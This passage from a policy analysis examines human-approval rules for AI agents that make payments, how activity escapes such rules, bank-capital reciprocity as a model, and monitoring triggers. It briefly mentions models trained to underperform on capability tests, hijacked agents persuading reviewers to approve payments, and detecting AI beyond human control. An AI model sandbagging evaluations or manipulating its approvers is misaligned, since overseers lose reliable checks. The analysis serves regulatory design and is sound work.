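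Four minutes of careful review would bring the cost to €1.32 per payment. If that achieved an r1 of 0.4, the rule would remove 57% of the old harm and pay for itself if that harm exceeded €2.32 per payment, almost the same threshold. On these assumptions, an approval rule for routine invoices is hard to justify unless agents make mistakes often, but one for large contracts could easily be worthwhile.

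The calculation also ignores competition. Vendors in the market lose up to 30 units of business, and some of it goes to bookkeepers, foreign suppliers and makers of free software. Firms that comply then compete with firms that don't pay for approvals, which may push more complying firms out of the market later. The calculation also leaves out a Brussels effect, which would reduce risk in countries without the law.

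Finally, the most careless firms may be the quickest to leave. If so, the displaced units had a risk above 1 before the law, and the 70 that comply had less risk to remove.

### What to measure first

The quality of approvals is the most important thing to measure. Moving r1 from 0.46 to 0.95, the range the trials suggest, changes total risk in the base case by about 0.34, while doubling the displaced share changes it by 0.15. The risk of self-hosted agents could matter even more if it includes disasters, but that is expensive to measure, whereas r1 can be tested before a law passes.

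The existing trials are a poor substitute because none of the three above involved payments, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most empirical research on oversight uses artificial checking tasks. Researchers could plant false invoices among real ones at volunteer firms and ensure that no money leaves the account. About 385 planted invoices would be enough to estimate the share caught to within 5 percentage points, if each were an independent test. Twenty firms receiving four a day each would supply that many in a week, though the trial should run for longer because reviewers' attention fades.

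Comparing losses on approved and unapproved payments would be easier but could give the wrong answer. The EBA and ECB found higher fraud rates for bank transfers with strong authentication than for those without it. They say this is because banks tend to authenticate the larger and riskier transfers.

One measurement would not be enough, because fraudsters adapt. The ECB warns that they increasingly trick customers into authenticating fraudulent payments themselves. Such manipulation accounted for 65% of the value of fraudulent bank transfers in 2023 and 74% in 2024. A hijacked agent could similarly give its reviewer a convincing reason to approve, which would raise r1 even if people reviewed as carefully as before.

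## Writing and monitoring a rule so that less activity leaves

The law in the worked estimate applied to vendors, exempted small firms and did not cover internal use. Its drafters could have chosen differently on each point. Most such choices make it harder for activity to leave the law's coverage by one route but have some drawback, and a few make another route easier.

### What the duty attaches to

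A drafter first decides whether a rule should apply based on where a firm is located or where an agent's action takes effect. The second option makes it harder for firms to avoid the rule by moving to another jurisdiction, as it did for Britain's share tax and the GDPR. In a payments law, the simplest test would be where the payer is established. The wholesaler then could not avoid the rule by choosing a foreign vendor.

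The drawback is that regulators have to enforce the law against companies abroad. The AI Act requires certain foreign providers to appoint a representative in the EU, which gives regulators someone to pursue but may discourage small vendors from selling there. *Red Teaming AI Policy* also recommends stating explicitly that a system stays covered when a person or a simple program passes on its output. A payments law could likewise count an approval only if the approver has seen the invoice and is accountable to the payer.

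The next choice is whether to regulate an activity or a type of company. Requiring approval for every irreversible payment above €1,000 would make it harder to avoid the rule by going through small bookkeeping firms, because their payments would need approval too. Caps on mortgages work the same way. Small firms would lose their exemption, but their burden would depend on how many large payments they make. The law would also have to add up payments to the same supplier over, say, 30 days, or agents could split them to stay below the threshold.

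The AI Act largely lets providers decide whether their own systems fall under its rules. *Red Teaming AI Policy* suggests that the EU consider having independent assessors decide instead, but the Act limits such assessors' role for now because few certifiers have enough experience with AI.

### Internal use and capability tests

A law can easily be written to cover internal use by applying to any agent that a company "puts into service", including for itself. The AI Act does this for high-risk systems. To enforce such a rule, inspectors need access to company systems, which costs money and puts trade secrets at risk.

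Whether this lowers risk depends on where the activity goes next. The worked estimate gave internal agents a risk of 1.0, approved ones 0.4 and self-hosted ones 2.5. If a share x of the internal activity moves to self-hosting and the rest complies, covering internal use helps only if

0.4(1 − x) + 2.5x < 1.0

so x has to stay below about 29%. If people catch as few errors as Anthropic's testers did, the risk under approval is 0.86 and the limit falls to about 9%. Legislators should therefore find out how well approval works before they extend it to internal use.

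A rule that applies only above a fixed amount of training computation misses more of the capable models as training becomes more efficient. Testing what a model can do narrows this gap, but it requires skilled testers, and a developer may train a model to underperform on the test. Testers can make this harder by choosing the tasks themselves and keeping them secret.

Britain's AI Security Institute has evaluated more than 30 advanced systems, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). But of the 24 countries the report assessed from public information, fewer than 40% had relatively stable arrangements for adversarial testing and safety audits.

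An agent's permissions are a better trigger for the payments law than computation or general capability, and they are easier to check. An agent needs a bank login to send money, however capable its model, and with a login it can send money to the wrong account even if its model is weak. Capability tests suit duties on developers, such as securing a model that could break into other companies' systems.

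### Duties on banks, cloud companies and identity services

An agent that escapes its vendor's rules still depends on other companies. *Using the NANDA Index Architecture in Practice* (2025), a paper on directories for agents, argues that infrastructure and security companies, rather than agent providers, could enforce many regional restrictions. Its example is American sanctions law, which requires banks to refuse to deal with listed people and countries.

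Requiring banks to ask for confirmation of payments narrows all four exits, because even a fully local agent needs an account. The bank has to send the request to a person through a channel that the agent can't use, or the agent may confirm its own payment. A firm could still escape the rule, but only by moving its bank account abroad.

The burden on lawful users depends on how the bank chooses which payments to question. Suppose that 10,000 of a million payments come from agents without approval. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the others would flag 9,000 payments correctly and 19,800 wrongly, so more than two-thirds of the delays would affect people who had done nothing wrong. Asking for confirmation of every payment above a fixed amount avoids this guesswork, but a clerk who has just entered such a payment must also confirm it.

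Identity services could issue each agent its own login, so that a bank no longer mistakes the agent for a clerk. But if every website required such a login, someone could compile a record of almost everything a person's agent does. Chocron and colleagues avoid universal registration by tracing an agent only after it has caused harm. In their scheme, the model provider accepts tracing requests only from an authorised body, limits how many that body can make and keeps a record for auditors. This scheme protects privacy better than universal registration, but it can't prevent the first unapproved payment.

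Cloud companies and model hosts are another possible checkpoint. Bollinger and colleagues consider traffic to the few providers of the most advanced models the most reliable place to detect agents. But hosts can't see approvals, and strict obligations on domestic hosts could push lawful customers abroad or into self-hosting. Requiring hosts to keep logs for a limited time and answer authorised requests would probably displace less activity than requiring them to police approvals.

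### Making it cheaper to comply than to leave

The other design choices block ways out of the rule, but a firm may not look for one if compliance is cheap. Spending one minute approving each invoice would cost the wholesaler €40,000 a year, while building its own agent would cost an extra €15,000. If that is its cheapest way out, it has no reason to leave when the law requires approval for at most 37.5% of its invoices, because those approvals would cost no more than €15,000.

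The law could instead require four minutes of careful review for 9% of invoices, such as large ones and those from new suppliers. This would cost €14,400 a year. If those invoices carried 80% of the expected harm and reviewers caught 54% of it, the risk would be 1 − 0.8 × 0.54, or 0.57. One-minute approvals of every invoice would cost nearly three times as much and, if reviewers caught 14% as Anthropic's testers did, would leave a risk of 0.86.

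The drawback is that nobody reviews the other 91%, and fraudsters would soon learn to send small invoices in a familiar supplier's name. Also reviewing a few randomly chosen invoices would make that riskier.

Vendors' costs matter too. A company that meets the EU's official technical standards is presumed to meet the corresponding parts of the AI Act, and *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) expects this to align compliance across the 27 member states. Adopting the same standards elsewhere could spare vendors from proving the same thing twice. So far the standards diverge. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), a model provider may certify its quality management against an international standard, while a company that builds a high-risk agent on that model has to follow a separate European one.

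### How bank regulators apply each other's rules

Some banking activity escaped British capital requirements because foreign banks' branches in Britain followed their home countries' rules. International bank regulators have since closed part of that gap through reciprocity, in which a regulator applies another country's requirement to its own banks' business in that country.

Reciprocity is built into the countercyclical capital buffer, part of the Basel III agreement that followed the financial crisis. A country raises the buffer when lending is growing dangerously fast and releases it when trouble comes. The rate normally ranges from zero to 2.5% of a bank's assets, weighted by risk. Under the Basel Committee's *Buffers above the regulatory minimum*, the borrower's location determines which country's rate applies, wherever the bank is based. A bank's own buffer is the average of those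 rates, weighted by where it lends:

buffer = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + ...

Here w is the share of the bank's relevant lending in each country and b is that country's rate. A German bank with 20% of its lending in Norway, where the rate is 2.5%, and 80% in Germany, where it is zero, needs a buffer of 0.5%. It can't avoid the Norwegian rate by lending from a branch or directly from Frankfurt.

Under the Basel Committee's *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026), the German bank's home regulator enforces the Norwegian rate, and Norway gains no power over the bank. The home regulator may demand more than the Norwegian rate but not less. Countries announce increases up to 12 months ahead, and a public website lists every rate. Reciprocity needs to be fast, because research published by the World Economic Forum (2015) found that leakage occurs soon after a country acts. The same research recommends making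 reciprocity largely automatic.

*Thinking beyond borders* (Cantone, Jahn and Rancoita, 2019) simulated a similar buffer for company loans in Ireland, Luxembourg and Malta. To slow lending by the same amount, regulators had to raise capital requirements by an average of 0.1 percentage points without reciprocity but only 0.01 points with it. The difference is large partly because the study covered only countries where foreign lending is important.

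### Where reciprocity stops working

Reciprocity is mandatory only among the Basel Committee's members and only up to a buffer rate of 2.5%. It would not have fully stopped the British leak, because Britain set different requirements for individual banks, while the buffer is one rate for a whole country. Cantone and colleagues note that the European rules they studied applied a 1% threshold to each bank separately, so many small foreign lenders could escape even if they were important as a group.

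A more serious limit is that the borrower can move money too. In *When foreign capital buffers come home*, Imbierowicz, Loeffler and colleagues followed German companies with subsidiaries in other European countries from 2014 to 2019. Ten of those countries introduced a capital buffer, while Germany's stayed at zero. Bank lending to a subsidiary fell by about 10.6% for each percentage point of buffer in its country.

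The German parents fully replaced the lost credit by lending to their subsidiaries themselves, and then borrowed more at home. Their bank borrowing in Germany rose by about 4.1% and their borrowing from other lenders by about 15%. Their probability of default rose by about a quarter. The banks obeyed the rule, but the risk it was meant to contain moved to Germany.

Reciprocity can also lead countries to set a rule at the wrong level. In the theoretical model in *The Cross-Border Effects of Bank Capital Regulation* (Bahaj and Malherbe), countries compete for scarce bank capital and are likely to set the buffer too high in normal times and too low in bad ones.

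### A version for agents

Under a reciprocal oversight rule, an American regulator would make American vendors apply French approval requirements when they serve French customers. France would no longer have to pursue each vendor across the Atlantic. Such a scheme would need several things that bank regulators already have:

- **A common scale.** A capital buffer is a single number. Countries would have to express their oversight rules in shared terms, such as whether a person must approve a certain kind of action, watch it or be able to stop it.
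- **A rule about location.** For a payment, this could be the payer's country. A contract between firms in two countries is harder, because both may want their own approval.
- **A public list of requirements.** Vendors' software could read it and switch on the right setting for each customer.
- **A capable regulator in the vendor's country.** The World Internet Conference found relatively stable arrangements for managing agents' permissions and tracing responsibility in only about a third of its 24 countries. Fewer than 30% had them for recognising each other's certificates and enforcing rules across borders.

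The scheme would also have to cover corporate groups. Otherwise a French subsidiary whose agent needs approval could have its American parent pay the bills, much as German parents replaced their subsidiaries' bank loans. Reciprocity would do nothing about agents that users build and host themselves, because those agents have no vendor for a foreign regulator to supervise.

Some agents would stay outside any such agreement. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that AI laws frequently exempt defence and national security.

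### Certifying countries

Reciprocity depends on regulators trusting each other, and a certificate could give them a reason to. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of firms. It would check whether a country had adopted minimum standards and could enforce them.

Countries would then refuse imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified places, and could also refuse to export advanced chips to those places. Each country is normally tempted to leave such enforcement to others, so Trager and colleagues suggest making it a condition of certification. A country that kept trading freely with uncertified ones would risk losing its own certificate.

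Aviation has a similar arrangement. A United Nations agency sets safety standards and audits countries, and the American aviation regulator can bar the airlines of countries that do not meet them. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, lists countries with weak controls and judges whether their laws work in practice.

But an agent's work is harder to check than an aircraft, which has to land. The work may cross a border as a short file, and a customs officer can't tell from a spreadsheet which AI system produced it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than goods and expect export controls to need further development. They designed the scheme mainly for the most advanced models, and it best suits rules on developing those models, which developers could otherwise escape by training abroad. For the payments law, a duty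 on banks would be much simpler.

Trager and colleagues preferred to leave contact with firms to national regulators, partly because countries fear that inspectors will leak industrial secrets. A later paper, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), proposes an agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites. The new agency could eventually send its own auditors into data centres.

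In July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia and Brazil, signed an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organisation (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). China says the organisation will promote cooperation and global governance. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of advanced AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). They also wanted countries to share incident reports (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026).

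Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly intend to set up a standards authority modelled on FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Such an authority would oversee firms but could not certify that a country's laws are adequate. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published in November, states that no country, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

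None of these initiatives yet makes market access depend on a country's certificate. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, are also moving apart, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group of countries could start a scheme and admit others later, which now looks more realistic than a worldwide one.

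### When countries disagree

Rules with wide reach create conflict when two countries claim authority over the same action. An American vendor might have to keep an approval log for a French customer even though another country's privacy law requires the vendor to delete it. Lancieri expects countries with similar interests to form clubs with common rules, but also sees strong pressure towards isolation.

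A drafter can reduce the conflict by applying the rule only to actions with a substantial effect at home, and by accepting a foreign approval that meets the same standard. Accepting foreign approvals makes it slightly easier to escape the rule by moving abroad, because a foreign approver may only click through a list.

### Leaving room for trials

Some displacement is useful because it lets people learn the effects of a banned activity. California, for example, now appears to accept many test miles that truck developers drive in other states.

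A regulatory sandbox deliberately allows such trials, with a time limit and supervision. Britain's financial regulator opened the first one for financial technology in 2016, inspired by clinical trials of medicines. According to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, there is little research on whether sandboxes work. Countries that introduced them tended to attract more investment in financial technology, but this is only a correlation. Sandboxes take up a lot of regulators' time and directly help only the firms they admit.

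The AI Act's sandboxes would not be a substitute for testing in a permissive country. Regulators can't relax the law for participants, and a system that completes a sandbox is not presumed to comply. A vendor that wants to test an agent making payments without human approval would get advice but no exemption.

The payments law could include an exemption that lets a vendor run unapproved payments for six months, up to €50,000 a month for each customer, if it shares its logs and covers any losses. Regulators would then see results that they would miss if the vendor ran the same test abroad. They should count these payments separately from displaced ones, because they can still oversee the activity.

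### What to record before and after

Monitoring has to start before firms respond to the law, and preferably before they know it is likely to pass. For a sample of firms, the baseline should record how many payments agents make, how many of those a person approves, where the agents run and how much money the firms lose to errors and fraud. It should cover at least a year, because many businesses are seasonal.

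Each exit then needs its own indicator:

| Exit | What to track | Likely false signal |
|---|---|---|
| Another jurisdiction | Bills of domestic firms that foreign affiliates or vendors pay | A company centralises its accounts to save money |
| Exempt category or small firm | Payments per employee at exempt bookkeepers; products that drop a regulated use from their description | Outsourcing was already growing |
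| Internal use | Firms that cancel a vendor's agent but keep buying access to models | Firms build agents to keep prices secret |
| Self-hosting | Anonymous surveys of what agents do on users' own hardware | Downloads and installations that nobody uses |

If 2% of firms host an agent themselves, regulators need survey answers from about 750 randomly chosen firms to estimate that share to within one percentage point. Regulators would also need to oversample large firms, because a few of them may make most of the payments.

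Bollinger and colleagues rate 12 kinds of evidence for detecting AI systems beyond human control, some of which could also help here. They consider traffic to model providers highly informative but only moderately easy to obtain. Procurement records and public code are easier to obtain but less informative. Activity at inhuman speeds or around the clock has little value because it is easy to imitate. They have not tested the method on confirmed cases.

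Ratios can mislead as well. The Basel Committee warns that the ratio of credit to GDP can rise just because GDP has fallen. Suppose agents make 100,000 approved payments and 10,000 unapproved ones outside the rule. If half of the approved payments stop, the unapproved share rises from 9% to 17%, although no payments have moved outside the rule. Regulators should therefore publish the counts as well as the percentages.

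### A comparison group and a trigger for change

Legislators could get the clearest comparison by choosing half the regions by lot and applying the law there a year earlier than in the rest, but the other half would go without protection for that year. Because firms might move work to the regions that start later, regulators would also need a third group of regions abroad with few business links to either half.

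Imbierowicz and colleagues could trace how risk moved because they had data on both the German parents and their foreign subsidiaries. Each country's supervisor saw only part of the chain. Regulators of agents would similarly need to link records across a corporate group. Otherwise, they would see a subsidiary's unapproved payments disappear but miss the parent's new ones.

The law should set review dates and state in advance what result would change it. Bank lending leaked quickly, but the GDPR's effect on data storage doubled between the first and second years. A first review after one year and a second after three would cover both patterns. For the payments law, the triggers might be:

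- **Reviewers catch fewer than 30% of planted errors in two successive quarters.** In the worked estimate's base case, total risk would then be above 0.64 instead of 0.43. Regulators would replace blanket approval with careful review of fewer payments.
- **Self-hosted agents handle more than 8% of the original activity.** If their share doubled every year, as in the earlier projection, this would leave about two years before the law did more harm than good. Regulators would move the duty to banks or reduce the cost of complying.
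- **The estimated total risk exceeds its level before the law.** The approval duty would lapse unless legislators renewed it.

Regulators should respond at least as fast as firms leave. Under the Basel framework, regulators give banks up to a year's notice of a higher capital buffer but let them use a released one immediately. An oversight rule could likewise give firms notice before a new duty and immediate relief from one that has failed. Relief may not bring back firms that have already left, since British lending and Californian truck testing both seem to have been slow to return. The trigger for responding to self-hosting therefore has to come well before the point at which self-hosting breaks even.
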